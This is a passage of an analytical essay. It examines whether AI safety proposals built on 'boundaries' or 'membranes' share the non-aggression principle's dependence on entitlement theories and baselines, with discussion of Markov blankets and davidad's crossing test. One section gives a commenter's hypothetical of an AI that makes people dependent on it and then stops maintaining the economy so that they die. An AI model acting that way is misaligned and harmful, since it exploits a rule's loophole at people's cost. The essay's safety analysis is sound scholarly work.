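# Do AI boundary and membrane proposals inherit the baseline problem of non-aggression?

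## The non-aggression principle, its dependence on entitlements, and the AI proposals that resemble it

The non-aggression principle, a rule in libertarian political philosophy, forbids starting the use of force against another person or their property but permits force in self-defence. Many libertarians treat it as the one premise from which the rest of their politics follows, and they use the same short argument to reject minimum-wage laws, public schools and public roads. Part of its appeal is that people need to agree on very little to accept it, since almost everyone already thinks it is wrong to attack an innocent person or to steal.

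Since 2022, several AI safety researchers have proposed a similar rule for artificial agents. A boundary, or membrane, is the layer that separates the inside of a living system or agent from its environment, as skin does for a body. An influence that passes through this layer other than by its normal channels is a crossing, and a crossing that the rule forbids is a violation. Advocates hope that an AI system that commits no violations would leave people alive and in charge of themselves, even if nobody had managed to teach it human values.

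Critics have long objected that the non-aggression principle contains neither an entitlement theory nor a baseline, and the objection may also apply to the AI version. Identifying who committed aggression requires an entitlement theory, which is an account of who has a right to which body, object, place or opportunity, and how such rights arise. Deciding whether an act made someone worse off requires a baseline, the state of affairs with which to compare the result.

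### Who owns the field

A man is walking across an empty field when a second man pushes him off it. An onlooker would see the same push whoever owned the field, and would say that the second man started the fight. On the libertarian view, the answer depends on ownership. If the second man owns the field and never gave the walker permission to cross, the walker is the aggressor and the push is a defence of property. If the walker owns the field, or nobody does, the second man is the aggressor.

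The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2013), in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, tells the same story with a club to the head instead of a push. He concludes that the principle's meaning is "entirely parasitic" on a theory of property. If "aggression" just means a violation of property rights, then those rights determine what the principle forbids, and the talk of violence is at best superfluous. In *The NAP is Back!* (2016), he no longer wants libertarians to reject the principle, only to stop basing a whole political theory on it, but he still objects that they use a moralised notion of aggression, one with claims about rights built into it. Several of his other objections concern the principle's absoluteness. It seems to outlaw driving and wood fires, because exhaust and smoke drift onto other people, and it cannot treat a small risk of harm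 differently from a large one. A libertarian could answer these objections by permitting minor aggressions, but that would not settle who owns the field.

Murray Rothbard, the American economist whose version of the principle Zwolinski mainly has in mind, accepted that it depends on a theory of entitlements. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) he imagines a man, A, who seizes B by the wrist in the street and takes B's watch. Without knowing the watch's history, a passer-by cannot tell whether A is a thief or is recovering a watch that B stole from him. Rothbard therefore rewrites the basic rule to protect only "legitimate or just property", since a rule that protected all property would oblige libertarians to defend a burglar's possession of stolen goods. He then explains what makes property legitimate. Each person owns his own body. Whoever first puts unused land or natural material to use,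 by mixing his labour with it, owns the result, and after that goods change hands by voluntary exchange. People cannot claim more than they use. Landing first on an island does not make Crusoe the owner of all of it, and someone who walks all the way round an unowned continent to mark its edge can claim only the edge, not the land inside. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, introducing Rothbard's work, says that words such as "aggression" and "invasion" cannot be defined without a prior theory of property.

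A charge of circularity goes further than a charge of dependence. A libertarian argues in a circle by defining aggression as the violation of property rights and then justifying those rights as protection from aggression. *Against Moralized Freedom*, an essay at libertarianism.org, finds this fault in a popular defence of property. If libertarians define liberty as freedom to do what one has a right to do, they cannot then use liberty to justify those rights. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen brought the same charge against Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state. On Cohen's reading, Nozick explains justice by the absence of restrictions on freedom and then explains freedom by the absence of rights violations. Cohen (1986) also wrote that libertarians regard property with the right sort of origin as safe from expropriation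 or limitation, however unequal the resulting distribution.

Rothbard avoids the circularity by deriving property from labour and first use, but his principle still depends on a theory of entitlements. Someone who thinks that land belongs to everyone in common may name a different aggressor for the same push in the same field. David Gordon of the Mises Institute replies that Zwolinski's objections all fail, and some libertarians regard this dependence as harmless. The dependence is a greater problem for AI designers, because a non-circular boundary rule could still be useless to a designer who has no entitlement theory to put into it.

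### Three baselines

An entitlement theory specifies what belongs to whom, but applying a rule against making people worse off also requires a baseline for comparison. For example, a man borrowed money from his brother and agreed to repay £50 a month. Out of gratitude, he has always sent £100, but this month he sends £50.

A status-quo baseline is how things are now, or how they normally go, whether or not that is just. The brother normally receives £100, so against this baseline the man has left him £50 worse off. An inaction baseline is how things would have gone if the agent had done nothing. The brother would then have received no money, so he is £50 better off. A moral baseline is how things ought to go, given people's rights and duties. The man owed £50 and paid it, so his brother is neither better nor worse off than he should be.

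Of the three baselines, only the moral one depends on a theory of entitlements. If the brothers had agreed on £100, its verdict would change and the other two would not. But the other two also require choices. A status-quo baseline requires choosing the period that defines what is normal, and there are two candidates for a lender who received £100 a month this year and £50 a month last year. An inaction baseline requires choosing what counts as doing nothing. If the man had set up a standing order for £100, the bank would have paid it without him, and he would have had to step in to cut the payment to £50. His brother would then count as £50 worse off instead of £50 better off, although he receives the same £50. Designers of impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires, face this choice too.

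In these terms, Rothbard objects to utilitarian economists because they use the status-quo baseline. He complains that they accept every existing property title as valid and so assume an ethic they have never examined. He illustrates this with a king of "Ruritania" who has seized his subjects' property. When the king sees that a revolt is about to succeed, he dissolves his government and divides the whole country among himself and his relatives as private land. An economist who starts from existing titles must then defend the royal estates against the people from whom the king took them.

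Dependence on entitlements and dependence on a baseline can each arise without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a moral baseline involves both. Suppose everyone agrees who owns a field and that nobody else has a right of way across it. The owner has left the gate open for twenty years, and villagers have used the path. One morning he locks the gate. The villagers are now worse off than they were last week, and worse off than they would be if he had left it unlocked, but they are not worse off relative to what he owes them. Whether he has made them worse off therefore depends on the baseline, even though nobody disputes the entitlements.

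If we keep the inaction baseline but leave open who owns the field, each man has changed the other's situation. The walker would have reached the far side if the second man had done nothing, and the second man would have had the field to himself if the walker had done nothing. The comparison gives no reason to call one change aggression and the other a defence against it.

### Where the AI proposals came from

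The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch opened the discussion in July 2022 with *«Boundaries», Part 1*, which presented the boundary as a concept missing from utility theory, the mathematics of preference and choice (Critch 2022). The index to his *«Boundaries» Sequence* proceeds from that gap to debates in the effective altruism movement, then to weaknesses in some approaches to AI alignment, and finally to existential risk. An October 2022 instalment gave a formal definition using Markov blankets, a statistical way to separate a system's inside from its outside. A December instalment restated a list of alignment problems in terms of boundaries.

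Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, collects these writings and a March 2023 explanation by Critch, who informally describes a boundary as an approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or abstract space. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border. He warns that he does not mean just any constraint or social norm. Few people dispute whose skin is whose, but people go to court over fences and to war over borders. A fence also separates a yard from the street equally well if a squatter built it.

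David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, included boundaries in a plan for AI safety. In August 2022 he sketched a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee its citizens a basic level of security and nothing more. The name comes from Nozick's term for the minimal state, as davidad has acknowledged. The watchman's utility function would depend on whichever citizen fared worst, and would penalize violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in the citizen's "baseline access to natural resources". So one of the earliest versions already contained an entitlement to resources alongside the rule about boundaries.

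The night watchman also departs from the libertarian model in its structure. The encyclopedia entry *nonaggression axiom*, at libertarianism.org, explains that the principle is what Nozick called a side constraint. It limits what a person may do without giving anyone the goal of minimising total aggression. A state may not conscript its citizens to deter an invasion, even if conscription would mean less aggression overall. An AI that maximises a score does have such a goal, and it could commit a small violation against one citizen to prevent a larger one against another. Lakin endorsed davidad's broad aim but disagreed with setting an AI to minimise violations. The difference affects how much entitlement theory a proposal needs, because an AI under a side constraint has to classify only its own acts, while an AI that polices everyone else's has to decide who is in the right in every dispute.

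In December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad stated the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which is that a small set of prohibitions people can understand is enough for existential safety ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). The full version, which Lakin quotes, concerns an AI's formal model of how the world might unfold over a limited period. The conjecture is that each possible course of events has certain features that people can understand, whose values are at most zero, and that humanity very probably avoids existential catastrophe if all of them stay near zero. It also includes the claim that holding them at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within scientific reach.

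The property davidad was looking for would follow from all the principles that humanity would endorse after ideal reflection, and would in turn imply that the AI does not kill everyone. He thought it plausible that such a property exists in nature for an AI to find, so that nobody would have to write it down from moral theory. His optimism came from the work of Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries.

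Chris Lakin joined this work in 2023. He published the compilation that May, argued for the word "membranes" over "boundaries", helped to organise a workshop on the subject that winter, and continued into 2024 with essays on agent membranes and the formalisation of safety. Safeguarded AI, the programme that davidad founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is still running in late 2026. ARIA (2026) reports that he has handed it over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists him as technical adviser and describes a narrower focus on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

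### Safety before full alignment

Full alignment would require an AI to grasp and pursue what people value, which nobody knows how to specify. These proposals are attractive because, if safety is a smaller and separable target, researchers can secure it first and take the rest of the problem more slowly. In one of davidad's analogies, someone who understands nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

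A person with a meter can measure sound pressure in decibels without knowing who owns the loudspeaker or how loud the street usually is. A boundary rule avoids the libertarian's difficulty if violations can be measured in the same way, but not if they are like trespass, which depends on who owns the land.

The smaller target also leaves out things people want. According to an April 2023 exposition of davidad's plan, quoted in Lakin's compilation, the AI probably could not use the rule to save people from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary and treatment would have to cross that boundary. The rule would cover deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

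Most alignment work starts from preferences. Critch wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences, so he deliberately avoids writing that humans "prefer" to have some boundary respected. He suspects that boundaries "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences or utility functions do. He also hopes they will help clarify several problems, including the plasticity of preferences, which is a problem because an AI that aims to satisfy people's wishes could change those wishes. He believes that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to apply across species and at scales from cells to institutions. Defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is, for davidad, a less ambitious target than "human values". He also finds it less unnatural, and less of a way to pass the buck, than corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

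Critch's claim about joints is the best reason to think that the AI proposals might escape the baseline problem. If a boundary exists in the causal structure of the world, as a cell membrane does, an AI could find by measurement where one agent stops and the next begins, before anyone raised a question of desert or title. Rothbard had no physical fact that showed where one man's land ends, so he had to argue for a theory of first use.

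D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, makes a case for putting safety first that does not depend on boundaries. He argues that an AI can be safe without being moral, and moral without being safe. An abusive chatbot that can reach only a few unbothered researchers is safe but immoral, while an AI with impeccable principles of some consequentialist kind might sacrifice many people for a greater good. Where safety and morality conflict over catastrophic risks, he prefers safety, partly because extinction is irreversible and partly because nobody will be certain that an AI has the right morality. But he defines a safe AI as one that does not "unduly" harm or endanger humans. He needs the qualifier because every act influences countless later events, some for the worse, so a ban on all harm might leave an AI nothing it could do. He leaves it to engineers, regulators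 and ethicists to say which harm is undue, and considers only harms so extreme that nobody would dispute the label. A boundary rule meant only to prevent extinction can limit itself in the same way. A rule that has to guide an AI through ordinary conflicts between people cannot, because deciding which harms are undue in those conflicts requires an entitlement, a baseline, or both.

### A test for inheritance

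A proposal inherits the baseline problem if two answers to "whose?" or "compared with what?" both fit its definitions but lead to opposite verdicts on the same act, and the proposal gives no way to choose between them. A borderline case in which a single answer leads to no clear verdict does not show that a proposal has this problem.

The non-aggression principle by itself fails the "whose" half of the test, as the example of the field shows. Rothbard's full theory passes because it assigns ownership to the first user, so his opponents have to attack his theory of property instead. A proposal that makes such a choice needs a defense of it, and the more defense it needs, the weaker its claim to be a minimal rule that requires no theory of values. The two halves of the test need separate answers because the repairs differ. Supplying a missing entitlement requires some account of rights, whereas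 a missing baseline can be supplied with a reference state, which an engineer can sometimes simply stipulate.

The test can be applied to a case described by a commenter on Lakin's compilation. An AI system automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run their civilisation without it, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die because they cannot support themselves. The commenter thought that such an AI would have respected everyone's boundaries and still committed an evil act. The bare rule to be tested is that an AI must not violate anyone's boundary by making that person worse off. The shutdown deprives everyone of food and power compared with how things normally went, but it deprives them of nothing compared with what happens if the AI does nothing, because stopping is doing nothing. The rule specifies neither baseline, so it fails the "compared with what"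 part of the test.

Stipulating the status quo as the baseline would show that people have lost something, but not whether they had any claim to the AI's continued labour, so the rule also fails to determine whose labour it is. Lakin addressed this second gap by replying that if the AI had promised to support people under an agreement, breaking that agreement would be theft. This reply gives people a contractual right to the AI's work, but it doesn't help anyone the AI made no promise to.

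## Finding the boundary: Markov blankets and the choice among them

An AI system must locate a boundary before it can respect it. To locate one by measurement alone, it needs a formal definition, and Lakin's later work relies on the one Critch gave in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022).

Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. Influence enters through the boundary's passive features and leaves through its active features. Together, the boundary and viscera carry out a decision-making process that maintains all of these properties.

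### From a Markov chain to a measure of leakage

Critch begins with Wₜ, the state of the whole world at time t in full detail. He treats the world as a Markov chain, so the next state depends only on the present one, perhaps with an element of chance.

He then divides the state into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system. The passive boundary, P, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, which one can think of as the system's perceptions. The active boundary, A, consists of the features that the viscera mainly control, which one can think of as its actions. The environment, E, is everything else. The four parts must account for the whole world without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space. When a woman reads a letter and answers it, the letter belongs to E, the pattern of light on her retinas to P, her thoughts to V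 and the movements of her hand to A.

With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the viscera only by way of perceptions, and the viscera affect the environment only by way of actions. The boundary is then a Markov blanket: for someone who knows the state of the boundary, the inside carries no further information about the outside, or the outside about the inside. Real boundaries leak, so Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is "directed" because influence enters through one set of features and leaves through another. He measures the leakage in each direction:

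Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits Y adds to a prediction of X by someone who already knows Z. φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Agg combines the values from every moment into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is therefore how much seeing the environment would improve a prediction of the system's next inner state and action, for someone who already knew its present state and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much seeing the viscera would improve a prediction of what happens outside.

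A friend's remark reaches a woman's thoughts through her ears, so it adds little infiltration. A drug slipped into her drink adds more, because it changes her thoughts in ways that her perceptions do not predict.

In a simple example, a lamp outside a machine goes on or off at random every second (E). The machine has a sensor that copies the lamp (P), a memory that copies the sensor (V) and a flag that copies the memory (A), each with a one-second delay. The present sensor reading and memory completely determine the next memory and flag. Knowing the lamp's state doesn't improve the prediction, so infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, because the memory doesn't affect the lamp or the sensor.

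Now add a transmitter outside the machine. Every second it sends a random "on" or "off" pulse, and with probability q the pulse overwrites the memory in place of the sensor reading. Suppose the sensor reads "on". Half the time the pulse is also "on" and makes no difference. The other half it is "off", and the memory then goes to "off" with probability q. Someone who sees only the sensor therefore expects the memory to differ from it with probability q/2, which leaves them with h(q/2) bits of uncertainty, where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂ (1−x). Someone who also sees the pulse has no uncertainty in half the cases and h(q) bits in the other half. Infiltration is the difference between the two:

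Infil = h(q/2) − ½ h(q)

This is 0.05 bits when the pulse overwrites the memory 10% of the time, 0.31 bits at 50%, and 1 bit at 100%. The calculation required no assumption about who owns the machine or whether the transmitter has a right to send pulses.

The calculation did require a choice of histories. If the pulse always overwrites the memory but is "on" in 99 seconds out of 100, infiltration falls from 1 bit to 0.08. If the pulse is always "on", infiltration is zero, although the transmitter controls the memory completely. Critch's formula measures how far the inside varies with the outside, and a constant influence produces no variation. If a jailer gives every prisoner the same dose of a sedative every day, the dose adds nothing to infiltration when the distribution contains only those days, but a good deal when it also contains days without the drug. Someone has to decide which histories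 belong in φ and how likely each one is, much as someone using a status-quo baseline has to decide which period counts as normal.

The calculation also required a decision about what counts as a perception. Suppose a coil inside the machine's casing picks up each pulse and holds it for a second before the pulse overwrites the memory. If an engineer counts the coil as part of the environment, infiltration is still one bit when the pulse always gets through. If she counts it as another sensor, infiltration is zero, because the memory now depends only on the machine's own perceptions. Critch's wording allows her to count the coil as a sensor, since the environment controls it.

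In general, moving a feature from the environment to the perceptions can lower infiltration but never raise it, and it leaves exfiltration unchanged. A search for the tightest boundary will therefore tend to classify a hole in the boundary as a sense organ. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) defines a blanket as the smallest set of variables that separates inside from outside. That requirement would stop the search from counting the whole street as part of a pedestrian's senses, but it would keep the coil in the blanket, because the blanket leaks without it.

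Garrabrant praised Critch's post but doubted the split between active and passive features. He expected that both sides, or neither, would seem to control some parts of a boundary, depending on how strictly one defines "control". Critch replied that the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors, could settle how much the viscera and the environment each control a feature. Garrabrant accepted that this gives a definite answer but was not convinced that it gives a natural one. For the coil, the Shapley value assigns all the credit to the environment, so it would also make the coil a perception.

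### Decision rules and rocks

The last part of Critch's definition concerns decisions. He uses "decision rule" for any function that takes the system's viscera, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for its next viscera and actions. The rule does not take the environment as an input, so it can be exactly right at every moment only if infiltration is zero, meaning that the environment has no direct effect on the inside. Critch defines a description error as the gap between the rule's predictions and what the system does, regardless of how wisely the system decides. One version is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If a rule fits well over some period, then infiltration during that period cannot have been large, and the system must have behaved in a way that did not soon destroy the fit.

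Critch concedes that his definition is somewhat circular, since a system survives as a decision-maker by perpetuating the particular way it makes decisions. Such circularity is common in definitions of life and need not be a fault, but it leaves the definition broad. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of a rock, which organises itself and has reasonably clear boundaries but is not sensibly described as an agent. Critch plainly means to exclude rocks, but it is less clear that his formulas do, because any function of the right type counts as a decision rule. A rock's next state follows from its present state and whatever is pressing on its surface, and under most conditions it remains a rock. Beck and Ramstead are more cautious about the mathematics, writing that the presence of a blanket indicates one possible way to divide a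 system into two interacting parts "and nothing else".

### Which boundaries count

The definition does identify a cell or a human body without mentioning rights. A biologist could in principle find the edge of a bacterium from data about what affects what, and two biologists with opposite views on property should find the same edge. Critch relies on this when he writes that preserving boundaries is a special kind of preference, whose meaning different parties can verify. He also needs it for his conjecture, which he labels speculation, that respect for boundaries emerges as a norm among living systems.

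But the same definition fits many things that overlap with bodies. Critch's examples range from cell membranes to national borders. A tumour cell has a membrane, takes in nutrients and acts in ways that keep it alive. A firm receives orders and invoices, makes decisions and sends out goods. Each of a person's cells has a boundary, and the person may belong at once to a family, a firm and a nation, whose memberships only partly overlap.

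Suppose that a union organiser talks to the workers of a factory in its canteen. Each worker hears her through their own ears, so she infiltrates no worker's boundary. But if the living system is the factory, with its workers as viscera and its front office and mailroom as perceptions, then her words have reached the inside without passing through either, which is infiltration. Adding the workers' ears to the factory's perceptions would avoid this verdict, just as the engineer could add the coil to the machine's sensors, but the definition does not require this. The workers' boundaries and the factory's boundary both fit the definition, yet they lead to opposite verdicts on the same conversation. A rule that protects every boundary the definition can find therefore fails the "whose" half of the test for inheritance.

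Lakin (2024), *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, makes a narrower proposal. It suggests that people might specify or agree on a minimal membrane for each agent or moral patient that humanity values, where a moral patient is anything whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Lakin also remarked that many membranes "are not valued, empirically", referring to the many Markov blankets that an all-seeing observer could find. The proposal is workable, but only because it uses what humans value to choose among these membranes.

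In the comments, one reader pressed Lakin on whether two friends who work well together form a larger being with its own membrane that needs protecting. The reader extended the point to families, parties, companies and cities, and took Lakin's remark about unvalued membranes to mean that each should receive some weight. The reader thought individual humans should receive most of it, and hoped a formula would produce this result without anyone writing it in, since the formula would also have to recognise bacteria and other organisms. When asked why it shouldn't be written in, the reader said that doing so might work as a backstop, but raised the cases of dogs and of people outside a protected group, such as citizens of another state. Another commenter doubted that a company whose staff all work remotely has any coherent membrane apart from its employees' bodies.

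No one in the exchange produced the formula. The reader who wanted one thought it would need a measure that reliably identifies agents from the pattern of causes and information. Even that measure would not determine the weights, because a tumour and a toddler could both score highly on it. Specifying a list of protected beings directly is more practical, and designers who only want to prevent human extinction have little reason to avoid it. The list requires a moral judgement about who counts, but a much smaller one than an entitlement theory requires, because it does not say what those beings own.

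The list still leaves some cases open. A commenter on Critch's post asked when a child acquires boundaries, since it has none before conception, grows inside its mother, and becomes independent only over many years. During pregnancy one human boundary lies inside another, so a designer who protects "humans" has to decide when the inner boundary starts to count separately. The same commenter asked how to treat someone who loses agency over several years before dying. These questions are hard, but they arise for every moral theory and concern few of the situations in which an AI might harm somebody.

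### Following something that moves

The definition also faces a technical objection, which Demski (2023) credits to Sam Eisenstat in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. If the world is modeled as a network of variables, each describing one small region of space at one moment, then a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. Suppose a cat in a hallway will run to the kitchen or the bedroom depending on where it hears a noise. A blanket that encloses both routes also encloses a lot of empty floor, while one that encloses neither no longer contains the cat once it moves. Watching which way the cat runs does not help, because a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of any variables.

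A modeller can avoid the problem by using a single variable for "the cat at time t", wherever the cat may be. Demski objects that a modeller who can write down this variable has already found the cat and does not need a Markov blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes one group of variables independent of another, not just a set of nodes in the network. The temperature of the cat's fur is one such quantity, and it can be defined without knowing where the cat is. Demski then added a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. He still saw a drawback to giving up that assumption, because Critch wants the boundary to have inputs and outputs. These are causal notions, and a quantity with no clear place in a causal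 network may not have them. A commenter suggested building a second, coarser causal model on top of the physical one, so that interventions in one correspond to interventions in the other. So the objection defeats only the simplest version of the definition, in which the boundary is a fixed list of places, but the repair needs more theory than Critch had supplied.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for finding boundaries takes data about many small elements and labels each one, at every moment, as environment, boundary or inside. It assumes that the environment and the inside never affect each other directly, then alternates between improving the labels and improving its estimate of how the three groups evolve. Among the divisions that fit, it favours those that make the overall behaviour simple. Because the labels can change, an element can begin as environment, become part of the boundary and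 end up inside. In simple numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a well-known chaotic system) and a simulated cell.

The fuse is the most relevant of these examples for organisms, because the flame moves along it while the burning material keeps changing. Some critics had argued that such turnover rules out Markov blankets. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a short commentary, argues that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so a stable blanket cannot be a feature of an organism. Letting labels change over time answers much of this objection, at least in principle. But a burning fuse and a simulated cell are very different from a person in a crowd, and Beck and Ramstead judge such an algorithm partly by whether its divisions agree with human intuition.

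Possati (2026) points out in *Design, Cups, and Blankets* that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support, without any guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. A designer of cups wants the surface that makes the cup work, which may not be the most statistically natural one. Possati therefore adds requirements, each with a target value, a tolerance and a weight, and penalises any division that violates them. These requirements determine which surface the method selects when the data are consistent with several kinds, including the limiting case where the data carry no information.

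Possati's paper is a single-author proof of concept about cups, and it doesn't show that data about human beings are ambiguous in this way. But it makes precise what the dispute over friendships and factories had suggested: an algorithm can detect several good boundaries, and a preference for one of them then has to come from outside the data. Possati bases that preference on the cup's function, while a designer of a boundary-respecting AI would have to base it on a judgement about whose boundaries matter.

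### Boundaries in the world or in the model

Critch hopes that boundaries match natural divisions in reality. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, question whether Markov blankets can support claims of this kind. They are criticizing the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses blankets to mark the edges of organisms and minds, rather than Critch. They distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that a scientist can use to work out which variables to ignore when predicting others. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real edge between an organism and its surroundings.

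Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. Anyone who wants a Friston blanket has to add philosophical assumptions about which models describe how the world is really divided. The argument then depends mostly on those assumptions, which the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not support.

Critch tries to avoid relying on a model by letting his variables stand for the complete state of the world. But no AI will have the complete state, so any boundary it computes will be a boundary in its model. Davidad accepts this. In a comment on Lakin's post, he explained that boundaries divide a causal model, itself abstracted from a more detailed physical model, rather than physical space. His test for a crossing depends on how well the abstract model predicts. Two AI systems with different abstractions could therefore find different boundaries in the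 same room.

How serious this is depends on which boundaries they are looking for. Any model good enough to predict what people do will probably have to treat each person as a unit, with senses as inputs and muscles as outputs, because so much behaviour depends on them. Two well-built models should then agree closely about bodies, even if neither can detect divisions that exist in the world itself. They seem to have less reason to agree about the edge of a family or a social movement, where many different groupings predict behaviour about equally well.

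### A thief's safe

Possessions raise a difficulty that better models would not remove. Ann keeps gold coins in a locked safe. One night Ben drills into it, takes the coins home and locks them in a safe of the same make. Critch counts the fence around a family's yard as part of a boundary, so it is reasonable to treat Ann and her safe as one living system. Before the theft, the coins were part of the system's inside and the steel walls part of its boundary. Almost nothing outside could affect the coins except through what Ann perceived and did, so infiltration was close to zero.

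After the theft, all of this is true of Ben. If the two are alike in other relevant respects, exchanging their names leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so Ben's boundary is as good as Ann's was. Because the measured boundary depends on who possesses the coins and not on who owns them, Ann infiltrates Ben's boundary if she drills into his safe to recover her coins, just as he infiltrated hers.

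The structure of the definition makes this hard to avoid. On Rothbard's account and many others, rightful ownership depends on a thing's history. Critch models the world as a Markov chain, in which the past affects the future only through the present. If two worlds are now identical, but Ben stole the coins in one and bought them in the other, the boundaries from now on will be the same in both. Real thefts leave traces, such as a receipt in Ann's desk or a neighbour's memory of the drilling. But somebody has to tell the AI that a receipt bears on who may open a safe, and the reason for telling it so comes from an entitlement theory.

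The definition does register the theft, because Ben's drilling was itself a large infiltration, so an AI that avoids infiltration would not commit such a theft. The AI could also have a rule to reverse the earliest infiltration on record and return the coins, but the result would then depend on where the record starts. Critch lets the history begin at "the earliest time of interest". If it begins the day before the theft, Ben is the intruder, but if it begins the day after, the only intruder is Ann. A history that begins fifty years ago might show that Ann's grandfather took the coins from someone else's safe.

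Starting the record as early as possible would protect whoever first enclosed the coins. That is a theory of entitlement by first possession, similar to Rothbard's theory of first use but cruder. A designer who adopts it will have to defend it.

Statistical boundaries also fit some people's possessions better than others'. A man who sleeps in a doorway has almost no statistical boundary around his bedding, because any passer-by can affect it, while the owner of a walled house has a very good one around everything inside. An AI that protected boundaries in proportion to how well they separate inside from outside would protect the house and leave the bedding almost unprotected.

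Wentworth's broader notion of a blanket offers one way to follow title instead. If a modeller may define a quantity that follows a cat from room to room, she may also define one that follows "whatever Ann owns", including stolen coins in Ben's safe. But she would have to know what Ann owns before she could define this quantity, so it couldn't help her find out. Demski's complaint that a modeller must first find the cat is strongest here. Wentworth could answer it for the cat, because a cat's body behaves as a unit that an algorithm might discover. That answer doesn't extend to Ann's coins, which behave like part of Ben's household.

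Bodies rarely raise this problem, because almost everyone possesses their own body, and most entitlement theories, including Rothbard's, also assign it to them. An AI that finds a person's skin by measurement therefore draws nearly the same line as a theory of rights would. An exception would be a kidney that a criminal surgeon removed from Ann and transplanted into Ben, since the measured boundary puts it inside Ben. But many people who would let Ann take back her coins by force would not let her take back the kidney, so they could accept the measured boundary even here.

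To protect bodies, then, a designer needs a list of beings, a set of normal histories and a decision about which channels count as senses, but hardly any theory of ownership. Protecting coins, fields and houses requires such a theory before the AI starts to measure. Without one, the AI will find out who controls each thing and protect that control, so it will defend Ben's safe against Ann.

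## Testing for a crossing: prediction error and the normal case

An AI system that models where a person ends and her surroundings begin still needs a test for whether an act crosses that boundary. Davidad proposed one in January 2024, in a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A reader had asked what "piercing" a membrane means and listed seven cases, including distracting someone by talking and enclosing their house in concrete.

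Davidad's test compares two models of the person. In the separated model, the outside world affects her only through her senses. The freer model divides the world into the same parts but lets any part affect any other. A more detailed physical model supplies the events that both try to predict, including what would follow from acts that the AI does not take. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the separated model less accurate, relative to the best freer model, than it would otherwise have been:

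Excess(a) = error of the separated model, given act a − error of the best freer model, given act a

Act a is a crossing if Excess(a) > Excess(a₀)

Here a₀ is what the agent would have done instead.

Suppose a man calls a woman's name and she turns round. The separated model includes a path from sound through hearing to thought, so it predicts her turning about as well as the freer model. If he instead sets off an explosive beside her ear, she falls unconscious. The separated model represents the bang only as something she hears, so it still predicts that she will probably turn round. The freer model can let the pressure wave act directly on her brain, so it predicts that she will fall. The gap between their errors grows, so the explosion counts as a crossing.

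Davidad therefore thinks that distracting speech is probably not a crossing. He sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, and judges an influence by whether it follows the usual flow of information through the senses. A sound crosses the boundary only if it causes damage that does not look like a change of mind, or if it exceeds the "operating conditions" under which the separated model works.

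Subtracting the freer model's error keeps ordinary unpredictability out of the result. If the woman chooses a restaurant by tossing a coin, both models predict her choice badly, and the difference between their errors is zero.

Because the test produces a number, it also avoids one of Zwolinski's complaints about the non-aggression principle, that it treats exhaust fumes as an attack and small risks like large ones. A passer-by's breath adds carbon dioxide to the air, but it does not noticeably worsen any prediction about the people nearby. Someone still has to decide how much error to tolerate. A commenter on the published dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) asked which toxins one could feed a person, and in what quantity, before committing a violation, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol. These are borderline cases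 on a single scale, and every rule that allows for degrees has them, so they do not show that the test has inherited the baseline problem.

### A house sealed in concrete

Davidad answers that enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside is probably a crossing, because in the model of typical human positions, people have a substantial ability to walk between nearby streets. He adds that if a person is "already effectively imprisoned", adding concrete would create no additional error.

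This answer relies on two baselines. "Typical" implies a status-quo baseline, and "additional" implies an inaction baseline if the builder would otherwise have done nothing.

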